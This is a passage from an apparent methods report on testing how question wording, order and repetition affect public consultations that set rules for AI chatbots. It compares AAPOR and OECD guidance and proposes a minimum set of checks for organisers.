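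These labels describe whether a rule would be adopted, not whether the wording affected answers. Agreement with the rule on earlier conversations rose ten points under the alternative wording, but the rule is labeled stable because it falls below the 70% adoption threshold every time. Agreement with the political rule rose six points, which is unlikely to be chance, but the rule is labeled undecided because agreement under the original wording is too close to 70% to tell whether it passes.

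The flip rate doubled from 10% to 20%, but with ten rules that is one extra flip. The labels are more informative because they show that the dose rule is the one whose adoption clearly depended on the wording. If a company published only the seven rules adopted under the original wording, readers couldn't tell that the dose rule was more sensitive to wording than the rule about citing sources.

With 70 votes per version instead of 1,320, each interval would extend roughly 7 to 12 points on either side. Most of the stable rules would stay stable because they are far from the cutoff, but the dose rule would become undecided. An organizer who collects too few votes should see more rules come out as undecided rather than stable.

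### What existing guidance requires

AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), amended in June, requires members to publish the exact wording and presentation of their questions, along with any earlier material that could reasonably influence the answers. They must also disclose instructions to moderators and chatbots, what they used AI for, and whether people checked its work. They may not describe AI-generated answers as a poll or survey. However, the code leaves recommendations on research design to other AAPOR documents, so an organizer who uses only one wording could still comply by disclosing it fully.

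AAPOR's *Best Practices* come closer to the checks above. They recommend a split-ballot experiment when researchers change a question they have used before, and some form of experiment when it is unclear which wording is best, as it often will be for a new rule about chatbots.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, focuses on who controls a deliberation. Chwalisz, in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, calls for a neutral question in plain language, organizers who work at arm's length from the commissioning authority, and participants who have the final say over the wording of their recommendations. The OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* add that people with diverse views should be able to review the design, that the results of online tools should be auditable, and that members should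 be free to write a minority report. These safeguards can catch a biased question, but they do not show whether two fair questions would have led to different recommendations.

| Check | AAPOR's code | AAPOR's best practices | OECD | Ghafouri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing questions or materials | Required | Recommended | Recommended | |
| Outside review or pretest | | Pretest | Review by people with diverse views | |
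| Alternative wordings | | If the best wording is unclear | | Proposed |
| Randomized order | | In some circumstances | | Proposed |
| "No opinion" option | | Especially for difficult questions | | |
| Repeated questions | | Some repeat interviews | | Proposed |
| Access for reanalysis | Expected, usually within a year | | Auditable results | |
| Participants' control of final text | | | Recommended | |

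The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, the newest guidance on AI in public participation, cites the 2023 constitution as an example of citizens helping to create an AI system. Its recommendations to governments include audits, openness about how they use AI, and ways for citizens to seek redress, but not tests of wording.

Syed and colleagues propose a stricter standard for platforms that choose which arguments each voter sees. The platform should publish its selection rule, and any participant should be able to recompute and contest what they saw. Polis publishes its formula, but its exports do not include each participant's probability of being shown each argument.

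### Objections to routine checks

Cost is an obstacle to the full design above, which needs 3,960 people. A basic split test, however, needs no extra participants, and using several wordings can make an estimate of support more accurate. Suppose the effect of wording on agreement has a standard deviation of five points across reasonable wordings of a rule. If 1,000 people all see the same wording, the combined standard error from sampling and wording is about 5.2 points at 70% agreement. If the organizer divides the same people among eight wordings and averages the results, the standard error falls to about 2.3 points. This assumes that someone can write eight wordings that both sides accept, which will be difficult for some rules.

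Organizers can also share the expense by running split-ballot experiments on an omnibus survey, which combines questions from several clients. NORC, an American research organization, describes this approach in its case study *An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions* (2024) and suggests it for projects that lack the time or money for traditional testing. The participants might differ from those in the main consultation, but a small company could test a few disputed rules this way.

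Fatigue matters more for checks that add questions. *Surveys*, a textbook chapter, warns that people may start answering at random if a questionnaire is too long. It notes that large surveys such as the General Social Survey reduce the burden by giving different groups different supplementary questions. Alternative wordings, reversed pairs and random order need not add questions, because each person sees only one version.

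Repeated questions add to the burden on participants. In the consultations Gelauff studied, the median participant cast 28 votes in about four minutes, and only 8.5% could be shown to have returned for another session. An organizer who wants answers weeks apart will probably have to pay people to come back. Repeating three randomly chosen statements for each participant within a session is easier, but 1,000 participants would provide only about 11 repeated answers for each of 275 statements. That is enough to estimate consistency across the whole process, but not for a particular rule.

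A company could also **choose convenient variants**. Two nearly identical wordings will make almost any rule look stable, while a harsh alternative can discredit a rule that the company dislikes. Vetoes from both sides prevent the harsh wording, but neither side has much reason to reject a harmless paraphrase. Reviewers should therefore propose their own wordings as well as approve the company's. AAPOR (2022) considers it unethical to use a survey to produce predetermined results, and an arm's-length team of the kind Chwalisz recommends would make this harder to do unnoticed.

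One objection is that sensitivity to how a question is asked may reflect real ambivalence, since many people have good reasons for both answers. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish such a weak but real preference from an answer that changes with surface wording or reflects no preference at all. A split test cannot always separate these cases. The organizer can also ask people what would change their answer, and might learn that most would accept a chatbot giving a dose if it included a warning, or if it were a hospital's chatbot rather than a general one.

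This is a good reason not to take "sensitive" to mean "invalid". It is also a reason to run the checks, because a single wording would have hidden the ambivalence. The greater danger is that companies start treating a low flip rate as a target. They could reach it most easily by asking only about honesty, respect and other things that nearly everyone supports, and would then decide the difficult rules without public input.

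### A minimum set, and checks for consequential rules

Every process can reasonably be expected to

- publish its exact questions, instructions and anonymized votes;
- show two approved wordings of each disputed rule to random halves of the participants, and report the pooled effect;
- include a few reversed pairs;
- randomize the order and record what each person saw;
- offer "no opinion" and report agreement with and without it;
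- repeat the analysis under a short, preregistered list of alternatives;
- ask a few hundred participants to approve the final text.

Only the last of these checks requires going back to participants. It belongs in the minimum set because no other check covers the sentences the model will learn from.

When a mistake could seriously hurt someone or a rule would remove an existing safeguard, it is worth paying for larger split tests, a repeat of the original wording with a new sample, and questions repeated weeks later. This applies to the dose rule but not to the rule about short replies. Parallel panels test a whole process instead of a single rule, so they make the most sense when a company plans to rely on a public constitution for a widely used model.

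The OECD similarly recommends that evaluations be as independent as the scale and length of a deliberation justify, and accepts that self-reporting can be useful for smaller ones. For AI rules, possible harm is a better guide to how much testing is needed than the number of participants, because a consultation of 300 people can determine a rule for millions of users. Even for a consequential rule, the larger test is unnecessary if support is high enough. If a rule needs 70% agreement and gets 97% under both wordings, another reasonable wording would have to lower support by more than 27 points to change the result.
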